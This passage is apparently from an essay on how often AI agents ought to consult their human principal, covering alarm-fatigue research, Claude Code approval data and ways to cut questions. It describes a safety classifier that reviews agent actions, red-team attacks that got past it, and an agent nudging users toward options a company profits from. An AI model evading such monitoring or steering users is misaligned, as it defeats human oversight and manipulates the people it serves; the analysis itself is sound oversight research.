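Much of the benefit in this model comes from searches that make a question unnecessary. Searching doesn't help when the options are incomparable and the agent already has all the relevant facts. No email or past order will show which option is better, because neither is, so in the model the chance that the records contain the answer is zero. A record of how the principal has settled similar choices might show which option she would pick, but not that it is better.

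If no search can succeed and the agents have finished their independent work, the best policy is to answer questions in order of urgency, so a score for each task is enough to set the order. Suppose three agents are waiting, with delay penalties of 4, 2 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time, so each answer takes two periods on average. Starting with the most urgent task gives an expected total penalty of (4 × 2) + (2 × 4) + (1 × 6) = 22. The reverse order gives 34.

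If the agents still have independent work, urgency alone may not give the best order, because some tasks can wait without harm while their agents are busy. Wang and colleagues show that their method's result is then at most twice as bad as the optimum. The method was optimal in 175 of 180 simulated sets of this kind and never more than 6% worse than the optimum.

But coordination can no longer reduce the number of questions. Each agent must eventually ask and each question needs an answer, so changing the order affects only the delay, not the burden of being notified and answering. If a deferral rule produces 330 questions a day, the person still has to answer all 330 under the best possible ordering.

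That conclusion depends on the model's rule that an agent never acts on a guess. The rule makes some sense when information is missing, because a wrong guess about a delivery deadline could ruin the purchase. When the options are incomparable, neither choice is a mistake of that kind, so the agent could pick at random and carry on.

The model can instead be used to calculate the cost of asking. Suppose two agents are waiting for a person who is available half the time, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period. If the more urgent agent asks, it waits two periods on average, at a cost of 8, and makes the other agent wait two periods longer, at a cost of 2. Picking at random would avoid both delays, as well as the costs of notifying her and of her answer. So asking is worthwhile only if having her make this choice herself is worth more than 10 plus those two costs, and the model doesn't include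 a way to value that.

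## How people respond when they are asked too often

People who deal with frequent alerts often respond less well as the alerts accumulate, but in the model of agents sharing one person, the person answers the fiftieth question as well as the first. Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions, and users of coding agents approve nearly every command the agent proposes. Several things could cause this alarm fatigue, and each would need a different remedy.

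| Explanation | Why people respond less | What should restore their attention |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | They have seen the same prompt many times | A prompt that looks new |
| Matching | Few earlier prompts turned out to matter | A higher share of prompts that matter |
| Rare targets | Something worth catching hardly ever appears | Important cases that appear more often |
| Overload | Too many prompts arrive together | Fewer prompts at a time |
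| Automation bias | A machine has already recommended an answer | No recommendation on the screen |

Most studies can't separate these explanations, and researchers seldom say how they would recognise alarm fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors and found a working definition of fatigue in only one. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, which assumes the link between the two that needs testing.

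### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors show how bad the load of interruptions can get. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that the monitors of 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive-care units produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which comes to 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

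Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even the true alarms rarely required treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can kill, and guidelines recommend treating it in hospital if it lasts at least 30 seconds. The monitors gave about 3,500 alarms for this rhythm, excluding 334 true alarms from one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem. Only 12 of the 3,500, about one in 300, were for true episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds.

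The alarms were also spread very unevenly across patients. One patient set off 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because nobody had raised the heart-rate limit to suit that patient. An agent's questions could be just as concentrated if it keeps facing the same choice between options it cannot rank.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not nurses' responses, so their figures describe conditions in which fatigue is likely. They mention one death, which the press reported in 2010. A monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

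Beyond such cases, the link between load and fatigue is poorly measured. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, experts generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue but lack evidence of how strong the effect is. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly different fatigue from those who worked fewer. A survey that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

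### Many overrides are correct

Responses to drug alerts are easier to study because prescribing software records them. If a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with one the patient already takes, the software shows a warning, and she can change the order or override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Override rates in the individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

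Doctors who override four warnings in five may still be reading them. For example, a doctor may override a warning about combining two drugs because the patient has taken both safely for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies in which reviewers assessed whether such overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, depending partly on the type of alert.

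Some overrides follow the advice in the warning. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). So in about three overrides out of five, the physician claimed to be following the warning's advice. But someone in a hurry can pick a reason from a menu without thinking, and O'Sullivan and colleagues consider reasons like "Will monitor" a poor guide to whether a doctor is fatigued.

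Other overrides are hard to defend. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and its reviewers considered only 85 of 289 overrides appropriate. Prescribers who had set off more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. Fatigue may explain the difference, but overriding could also lead to more alerts, because a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps prescribing the drug will keep setting it off.

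A high override rate is weak evidence that people have stopped paying attention. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing different types of alert. If doctors override every type at a similar rate, regardless of relevance, they have probably stopped telling the types apart. If the rates differ, doctors are still reading at least enough of each alert to recognize its type.

### Too many alerts, or the same one too often

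Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether overload or habituation better explains why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They used three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at community health centres in and around New York. The clinicians had received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

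The records showed that clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, as we would expect if overload is the problem. Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance did not vary with how many patients or visits a clinician had.

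A 30% drop in the acceptance rate per added reminder is steep enough that sending more reminders can reduce the number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If the drop is causal and continues at higher numbers, she would accept only about 7% of six reminders, or 0.4 per visit. Similarly, if an agent added three minor questions to three important ones, people might pay less attention to the important ones.

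But the extra reminders may not have caused the drop. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have good reasons to put some of them off. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only with a rough score. They also cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Better evidence for overload comes from a randomised trial they mention, in which health workers' odds of recalling a public-health message fell by 41% for every extra message they got each week.

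Timing may matter as well as volume. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An agent's question is also likely to arrive while its principal is busy with her own work.

If clinicians habituate to reminders, they should respond most to a new one in its first months and less as they get used to it. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders for long enough to check, and only one showed this pattern. It was a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

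Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have got used to reminders in general before any of the six appeared. One trial did find a decline, with clinicians' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a study falling from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Some alerts hold people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode between 34% and 40% of these warnings every year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. The warnings were rare, at 2,361 in five years, and each relied on a genetic test result the doctor might not have had in mind.

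### Learning which alerts are worth reading

The painkiller warnings fit the matching explanation, in which people learn how often a kind of alert is useful and respond to it about that often. On this view, the number of alerts matters less than the share that are useful. A doctor might respond to nearly all of fifty reliable warnings but hardly any of ten unreliable ones.

Repeated alerts fit this explanation too, because a doctor who has already decided that a warning doesn't apply to a patient learns nothing from seeing it again. In the New York data, clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient if a clinician had overridden the first one, and 52% if the clinician had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

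If matching is right, removing useless alerts should make people respond more to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after their hospital removed irrelevant alerts. But the rate could have fallen even if the pharmacists responded to relevant alerts no more often than before. Suppose they override every irrelevant alert and 86% of the relevant ones. If half the alerts are irrelevant, the overall rate is 93%, and removing those alerts lowers it to 86%.

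Matching can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to read a command that a coding agent wants to run, and one command in 500 would do damage that takes an hour to repair. Someone who reads all 500 spends just over two hours to save one hour of repairs. Skipping them is reasonable unless a bad command could do far more harm, such as deleting a company's database. But people may keep the habit of skipping when the stakes rise.

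### When the important question is rare

An agent may ask fifty questions about fonts and flight times and then one about which school a child should attend. Psychologists study a similar problem in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. When targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of those that appear. In some experiments, the share missed rises from 10% to 30–40% for this reason alone. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, so training doesn't prevent the effect.

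*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before saying they had found one. This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which suggests that the published average is too high. There was no reliable difference in how well people could distinguish targets from other items.

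The shift was bigger when people found out after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people nearly always learn that nothing was there, so they come to expect nothing. A principal choosing between incomparable options gets no such feedback, because there is no right answer, so this part of the effect should be weaker for her.

The effect can even reverse. In experiments where people sort items into categories without feedback, they count more borderline cases as members of a category when clear cases become rare. Someone whose AI seldom asks about anything serious might similarly begin to agonise over trivial choices, such as fonts. Nobody seems to have tested this with questions about preferences.

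Mind wandering is probably the bigger danger for her. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

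People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for much of the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets. The result depends on people's own reports of mind wandering, and some of the statistical models fitted almost equally well. But nobody in the experiment got feedback on accuracy, so lapses like these could just as easily affect someone answering an agent's questions.

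### When the agent suggests an answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of using one's own judgment. The other explanations in the table depend on earlier prompts or on how many arrive together, but automation bias could affect how a person answers the first question an agent asks.

In records from the New York health centres, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, more than four times the physicians' rate of 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may be because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and so rely more on the software. Nurse practitioners may also follow guidelines more closely. Both rates are so low that the comparison doesn't establish much.

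If people rely on a machine more when they have less to set against its advice, incomparable options are an extreme case. The principal has reasons on both sides and none that settles the matter, so a suggestion from the agent may be enough to sway her, even when she has read the question carefully.

Hospital override rates could also understate the problem for an agent that recommends an option. A tired doctor can most easily dismiss the software's advice and keep her own order, while a tired principal can most easily approve the agent's suggestion. Fatigue and automation bias therefore have opposite effects in the hospital, and each may hide some of the other, but with the agent both lead to approval. If the agent listed the options without favoring one, the principal would at least have to pick.

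### How users answer coding agents

The prompts most like a deferral rule's questions come from coding agents. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command that could change something. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of these requests, so they approve 97%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

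As with drug alerts, the low rejection rate for commands doesn't by itself establish fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time, which is evidence against fatigue. People who had stopped paying attention to the prompts would treat plans and commands alike, so by the test Ray and colleagues propose, these users still distinguish between the two.

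Matching would explain the difference. If a plan takes three minutes to read and needs changing 39% of the time, reading it saves time on average as long as catching a bad plan saves more than about eight minutes. Few commands are nearly as worthwhile to review. This is mildly encouraging for a deferral rule, since a choice between two approaches is more like a plan than a command. But users see far fewer plans than commands, and they might reject a smaller share of plans if they saw them as often.

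Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice a command they should refuse. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

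The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alarm fatigue. But it accounts for only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may have picked up the habit of approving requests in their own work before the study. Others may have trusted the agent, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to code that wasn't theirs. If many approved for these other reasons, asking fewer questions would help less than the fall suggests.

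The set-up makes it hard to say how the testers would behave at work. They used an environment built for the study, where a bad command could do them no harm, and this probably made them less careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful.

The fall within sessions could have another cause too. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If the command came at a set time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have approved it whenever it appeared. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people do.

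By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes hospitals where nursing staff similarly disabled alarms on purpose because earlier experience with them had been so exhausting.

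Switching prompts off also distorts the approval rate, which covers only the prompts that still appear. If people switch off mainly harmless prompts, a higher share of the rest should deserve refusal, so a 97% approval rate would suggest more mistaken approvals. If the most impatient users leave altogether, those who remain may be more careful than average.

### Questions with no wrong answer

It is unclear whether rubber-stamping matters at all when the options are incomparable, because there is no correct answer to miss. A tester who approves a dangerous command has made a mistake, and a doctor can miss a true alarm, but someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona without thinking has made no mistake if neither holiday is better for her.

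A careless answer is arguably harmless when the options are incomparable, because neither option is worse than the other. The principal loses only the time it takes to click, and careful thought would have taken longer without finding a better option. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses, but no such fall can occur if every response is appropriate.

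A more accurate trigger could also make people less attentive. Hospitals try to regain doctors' attention by removing false alarms, so that the remaining alarms are worth answering. If a designer similarly removes every question where one option is better, the principal is left with questions where thinking never gets her a better option. If her attention depends on how often thinking helps her choose better, she will learn to stop reading the questions. She would keep reading them only if she cared about making the choice herself.

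In practice, no trigger is accurate enough to make an agent ask only when options are incomparable. The agent will also ask when it is merely unsure what its principal wants, and she may then have a clear preference. Suppose that 70 of an agent's 100 questions involve incomparable options and that she has a clear preference in the other 30. If the agent suggests one of two options at random each time and she always says yes, she will end up with the one she likes less about 15 times.

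Those 15 mistakes would be very hard to find. A doctor who wrongly overrides an alert may later see the patient fall ill, but a principal whose agent books the hotel she would have liked less has an acceptable stay and never thinks about the other one. She also learns from the 70 questions with no wrong answer that saying yes is fine, which makes the problem worse.

Answers that are harmless one at a time can also do harm together. Suppose a calendar agent often has to choose between a client dinner and an evening with friends, and on any given day neither is better. If the agent always suggests the client dinner and its user always agrees, she may go a whole year without seeing her friends, which she would never have chosen. An agent that tossed a coin would have given her a mixture. The danger is greater if the company behind the agent earns more from one kind of option, because it can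 steer her without suggesting anything she would have reason to refuse.

A careless yes can also reduce the number of later questions, because the agent may mistake it for a real preference. Take the earlier example of A = (10, 2) and B = (4, 9), which tie at a weight of about 0.54 on the first dimension. The agent allows weights from 0.4 to 0.6, so it cannot rank the two options. It asks the user and suggests A, and the user says yes without reading. If the agent treats this as a real preference, it will rule out every weight below 0.54, and the share of random pairs it cannot rank will fall from 12.6% to 3.8%.

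One thoughtless click has removed more than two-thirds of the agent's future questions. If the agent had suggested B, the same click would have pushed the weights the other way. In both cases, the agent has learned only what it suggested, but a designer who saw it asking fewer questions might think it had learned what she wanted.

A principal who has stopped reading her agent's questions may not be bothered by them, so the designer can't rely on her to complain. Similarly, one person interviewed in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue from alerts at work because staff there didn't rely on them.

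Even if the agent asked only when the options were incomparable, a click made without thought would not be the commitment that Chang wants from the person. This objection is convincing for a choice between careers in law and philosophy, but less so for a choice between sorbet and pie, where many people would happily let the agent pick. Someone who tells her agent to stop asking about desserts has at least made one real decision, while someone who approves fifty desserts without reading has spent time without making any.

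Rubber-stamping is harmless only if the options really are incomparable, the agent's suggestions aren't biased, the agent learns nothing from the answer, and it doesn't matter whether the principal makes the choice herself. If all four conditions hold, the agent could have chosen at random without asking her.

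## Reducing the number of questions

### Picking without asking

The easiest way to reduce the number of questions is to let the agent pick an option itself whenever little is at stake. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein explains a distinction that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in a 1977 paper. People choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and they pick when they are indifferent and just take one. Sunstein thinks people pick constantly, at the grocery store, online and even in the voting booth, and that the great advantage of picking is that it is easier than choosing.

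Someone who cannot rank two options is not indifferent between them, so this definition doesn't cover incomparable options. But Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also think that someone who could compare hotels in detail may rationally just pick one to save time and effort. An agent can justify picking between incomparable options in the same way, because not asking saves the principal's time regardless of why the options are unranked.

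Wang shows the limits of picking with two examples. A tourist who can't rank Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, against Lisbon, which is cheaper, may as well toss a coin. Sartre's student can't rank staying with his mother against joining the Free French, but tossing a coin to decide that seems wrong. The small-improvement test gives the same result in both cases, so the agent needs a separate measure of what is at stake.

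Chang objects to coin tosses in small cases too. In *Hard Choices* she calls it "intrinsically irrational" to settle a choice between careers by coin toss, and in her chapter on AI she says that flipping a coin is never "intrinsically permissible" in a hard choice. She thinks that even choosing a dessert or a toaster oven can be a hard choice, so her view seems to rule out picking altogether.

The best reply depends on the word "intrinsically", by which Chang means "on the basis of how the options relate to one another". She contrasts this with extrinsic grounds, such as saving time. So on her claim, a coin toss can still be permissible because the toaster isn't worth the attention. She also says that people who drift into an option, without putting their will behind it, respond as rationally as people who commit. If a person may drift into buying a toaster, it is hard to see why they may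 not have their agent pick one.

Chang could answer that drifting is still something the person does herself, and that even a haircut can help make her who she is if she commits to it. This supports letting the principal say which small choices she wants to make herself, but it hardly justifies asking her about every small purchase, such as a toaster.

Saving time is a weaker excuse for picking without deliberating when the choice is important. In *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, Tenenbaum (2024) points out that deliberating often takes almost no time from other activities, because people can think about big decisions while running or commuting. He imagines Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues about early retirement and has always found their options on a par. Now she faces the same decision and is practically certain that her own options are on a par too. Tenenbaum thinks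 it would still be bizarre for her to pick one without deliberating. If he is right, an agent can be correct that neither option is better and still should not pick one without deliberating.

Other philosophers also treat arbitrary picking as a problem in hard cases, for example in *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025). *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* counts a choice as hard only if it concerns ultimate ends, the things a person pursues for their own sake. On that view, choosing a toaster would not be a hard choice, and most of an agent's other work would not involve hard choices either.

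High stakes don't always call for a question, though. *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox, and is ethics a waste of time* gives the example of a coin toss to decide whether to end life support, which few people would accept. But Tenenbaum also describes a doctor with two patients, one of whom a drug would save, who cannot find out which. The doctor should just pick one and give them the drug. A life depends on this choice too, but the doctor has the same reasons to treat either patient, so more thought would not help.

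An agent that picks also needs a record of its picks, so that it doesn't end up with a worse option through a series of trades, as in the earlier swaps of pie and sorbet. Chang (2005) argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that when options are on a par, whether someone may choose either one depends on her other choices. Several agents working for one person would have to share this record, or one could undo another's gains.

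How the agent picks also matters. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. An agent told to "just take one" might always take the first option on the list, so a seller might pay to be listed first. A fair coin toss between the listed options removes the advantage of being first.

This method fails mainly when the agent misjudges the stakes. A hotel that looks like any other may be where the principal got married. Chang's discussion of certainty in *Hard Choices* suggests that the agent needs more confidence when more is at stake. Someone can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights to keep walking to work, but she needs far more confidence that she didn't leave her baby in a parked car. Similarly, a 5% chance of wrongly treating a choice as trivial might be fine for hotels but not for medical appointments.

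### Asking only when enough could be lost

When the options have scores, the agent can calculate the most that each pick could lose under any permissible weighting. For the earlier example of A = (10, 2) and B = (4, 9), with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first dimension, the losses are:

| The agent picks | Loss at weight 0.4 | Loss at weight 0.6 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
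| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

B is the safer pick, because no permissible weighting puts it more than 0.8 behind. If a question costs more than 0.8, the agent should pick B without asking. In general:

**ask only if the largest loss from the safest pick > cost of a question**

This filter can remove many questions. In the earlier model with two uncorrelated, normally distributed scores and the same range of weights, the share of pairs that lead to a question falls from 12.6% to 6.3% if the burden of a question equals a tenth of a standard deviation of the scores. If the burden is a fifth of a standard deviation, the share falls to 2.6%.

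An obvious objection is that the filter measures a person's values and her attention on one scale. In *Hard Choices*, Chang doubts that even the values share a common unit. If one unit could measure both children and beach holidays, she says, losing a dear child might be worth twenty holidays, and losing a troublesome one only ten. A unit that also measured the attention needed to answer a question looks even less plausible.

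The objection raises no new problem for a designer who uses the unanimity trigger, because weights such as 0.4 and 0.6 already assume comparable scores. A designer who chose dominance to avoid that assumption can't use the filter at all. But people can often compare things without a common unit, as Chang herself stresses. A principal may know that she would rather accept either of two hotels than spend two minutes on the question, even if she can't put a number on her time.

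Sometimes the principal won't be able to compare the largest loss from not asking with the value of her attention. If any value from 0.5 to 1.5 is reasonable for her attention, a largest loss of 0.8 falls inside that range, and whether to ask is itself a hard choice. Asking her to settle it would use up the attention the agent is trying to save, so someone, preferably the principal, has to set the cutoff in advance.

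The usual way to decide whether to ask avoids worst cases and uses averages instead. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz described such an approach for software that must choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. The underlying idea is the value of information:

**value of asking = expected result with her answer − expected result of the best pick without it**

Suppose the principal has one true weight, and the agent knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Without asking, the agent should pick B, which is ahead by 0.5 on average. Her answer would change the pick only if her weight is above about 0.54, which has a 31% chance. A would then be ahead by 0.4 on average, so asking gains 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.12, on average, compared with a largest possible loss of 0.8 from not asking.

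This calculation doesn't work when the options are incomparable, because she has no true weight to reveal. Wang makes a similar point about robust optimisation, which protects against the worst case when some quantity is unknown. Robust methods assume that correct weights exist, whereas Wang's design assumes that none do, even when nothing is uncertain. The agent gets 0.12 only if it treats the permissible range as a range of guesses about a true weight, which doesn't exist. If it instead assumes that there is nothing to learn, it gets zero and never asks.

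On Chang's account, an estimate of zero leaves out the main benefit of asking, which is the reason the principal creates by committing to an option. The agent can't include that reason by predicting which option she prefers, because she prefers neither until she commits. The largest-loss filter doesn't measure this benefit either, since it only limits how badly a pick could turn out by any standard she might reasonably adopt.

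The filter also treats each choice separately, and small losses add up. If the agent chooses between A and B a hundred times and always picks B, the total loss at a weight of 0.6 is 80. It does better by picking A in 4 cases out of 13 and B in the rest, which makes the average loss about 0.55 at both ends of the range, or 55 over a hundred choices. A single question that settled all hundred could therefore be worth asking even at a cost of 40, fifty times the limit for one choice.

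### Settling a class of choices once

A standing policy is an answer that the principal gives in advance for a class of choices. The rules for sharing donated livers work this way. One rule in the study Wang describes ranks every patient in the country by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital.

In an invented example, one patient has an urgency score of 34 and is 400 kilometres away, while another has a score of 28 and is 50 kilometres away. If the penalty is one point per 50 kilometres, their totals are 26 and 27, and the nearer patient gets the liver. If it is one point per 100 kilometres, the totals are 30 and 27.5, and the sicker patient gets it.

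Policymakers face a hard choice when they set this penalty. Sharing livers more widely gives sicker patients a better chance and reduces differences between regions, but it also requires longer journeys, costs more and puts the organ at greater risk. However, policymakers make this choice once, and they can see effects that aren't visible in any single case, such as total deaths and how access varies across the country.

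A principal could get the same advantage if her calendar agent asked her to choose between policies instead of asking about each dinner. One policy would mean about 40 client dinners and 10 evenings with friends a year, and another about 25 of each. She would answer only one question, and she would see the pattern that a long run of separate answers would hide.

She should set the policy explicitly, because the agent can't safely infer it from her past choices. Wang gives three explanations for why someone might choose Lisbon: they preferred it all along, they picked it arbitrarily, or they found the choice hard and then made up their mind. An agent that sees only the booking can't tell which explanation is right, and the booking could justify a policy of favoring cheap cities only if she had preferred Lisbon all along or had made up her mind after finding the choice hard.

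The drawback of a policy is that she no longer decides the individual case. She may want that for dinners. But for a decision like Mary's, Tenenbaum's argument applies to policies as much as to picks, because knowing how a class of choices usually comes out doesn't excuse her from thinking about her own. Someone else may also have set the policy. Wang notes that developers already settle some trade-offs when they train a language model on a list of written principles, before any user has a say.

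Old answers can stop applying for several reasons. A new consideration may appear, as when a principal who told her agent to book the cheaper flight develops a bad back. Prices or stakes may move outside the range she had in mind. The results may differ from what she expected, for instance if the client dinners all fall on Fridays. Or she may change her mind, and Chang says in *Hard Choices* that people can undo a commitment "even in the next moment". A policy therefore needs limits on what it covers, a review date and an easy way to cancel it.

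Without such limits, a policy can cover far more than the person had in mind. Claude Code users often write shell rules like this. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% have rules that are practically as broad, such as one that allows any Python script. Someone who got tired of approving one harmless script may have approved every future script as well.

### Batches and plans

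Questions that no policy covers can still be asked in batches, which reduces interruptions but not answering time. The earlier illustrative estimates were two minutes per answer and 1.6 minutes per interruption, which covers getting back to work and an average allowance for mistakes. At those rates, answering 60 questions a day one at a time takes 3.6 hours. In three batches of 20, the interruptions take about 5 minutes instead of 96, and the total falls to just over two hours, two of which are answering time that batching can't reduce.

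Batching delays the answers. If the three batches are evenly spaced over eight hours, a question waits 80 minutes on average before the principal starts on the batch. That delay is no problem for an agent with other work to do, but it makes batching useless for one holding a seat on a flight. A long batch may also lead to the careless answers that batching was supposed to prevent. I have seen no study that measures this for an agent's questions.

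Batches also help when the choices are related. Chang argues that whether someone may choose either of two options can depend on her other choices, so the principal is better placed to answer when she can see those choices together. A request to accept a client dinner may look reasonable on its own but not in a list of five for the same week. If the batch arrives the evening before she has to answer, she can also think about the hard choices on her way to work, when by Tenenbaum's reasoning doing so is little burden.

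Asking about plans reduces the number of questions further, because one answer covers many steps. In a typical Claude Code session, one plan covers about 40 actions, and users push back on plans much more often than on single commands. A travel agent could propose a whole trip instead of asking separately about the flight, the hotel and the museum.

But a principal who approves a plan may not have made each choice in it. Five hard choices with two options each produce 32 possible plans, which is more than most people would want to read. The agent will show two or three, and by leaving out the rest it makes some of the choices itself. The principal may also accept a plan because she likes the flight, without noticing that it also settles the choice of hotel. An agent can reduce this problem by marking the places where it could not rank the options. It will still have to ask her or choose for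 itself when something comes up that the plan does not cover.

### Letting software decide what reaches the person

Another approach, which coding agents moved toward in 2026, is to put a second program between the agent and the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that Claude Code's default prompts kept people from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, a program called a classifier reviews each action before it runs and labels it safe or risky.

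The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets safe actions go ahead. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts. Anthropic made this classifier-based mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

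In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused. Its performance held steady in long sessions. In a separate pilot, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

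These are a company's figures for its own product, and a high catch rate doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. There is a hint from one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block. In the other 90%, the classifier gave the agent no reason to interrupt anyone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

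The classifier can do this well because its decisions usually have a factually correct answer. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anyone could check that the role gave more access than the user had requested. Testers can therefore build a set of bad commands and count how many the classifier catches.

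No one could build such a test for incomparable options. If the principal asks for a city break, Lisbon and Barcelona both fit the request, and neither choice is irreversible or destructive. Neither a filter that always chose Lisbon nor one that always chose Barcelona would make a mistake, so nobody could say which was better. Training a filter on more data would only teach it to imitate the choices in that data.

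Wang thinks a filter could still, in theory, learn to predict which choices people find hard, but that this is impractical. Records of behavior seldom show whether people found two options incomparable or equal, and most people would need training to label the difference reliably. A small group of experts could do the labelling, but they wouldn't represent everyone else.

A filter can apply the other methods by estimating whether a choice is important enough to ask about, whether a standing policy covers it, and whether that policy is out of date. The principal can check these judgments by looking through a sample of the choices the agent made alone and saying which ones she would have wanted to see. Without such a sample, she would not know which questions the filter had wrongly held back.

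### From 330 questions to 20

The 330 questions a day in the earlier example came from ten agents that each test 200 choices and cannot rank the options in one case out of six. The table starts from that figure and applies the methods in order. Every other number in it is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Step | Assumption | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No reduction | 330 |
| Pick when little is at stake | 60% of the questions are trivial to the principal | 132 |
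| Largest-loss filter | It removes a third of the rest | 88 |
| Standing policies | They cover three-quarters of the rest | 22 |
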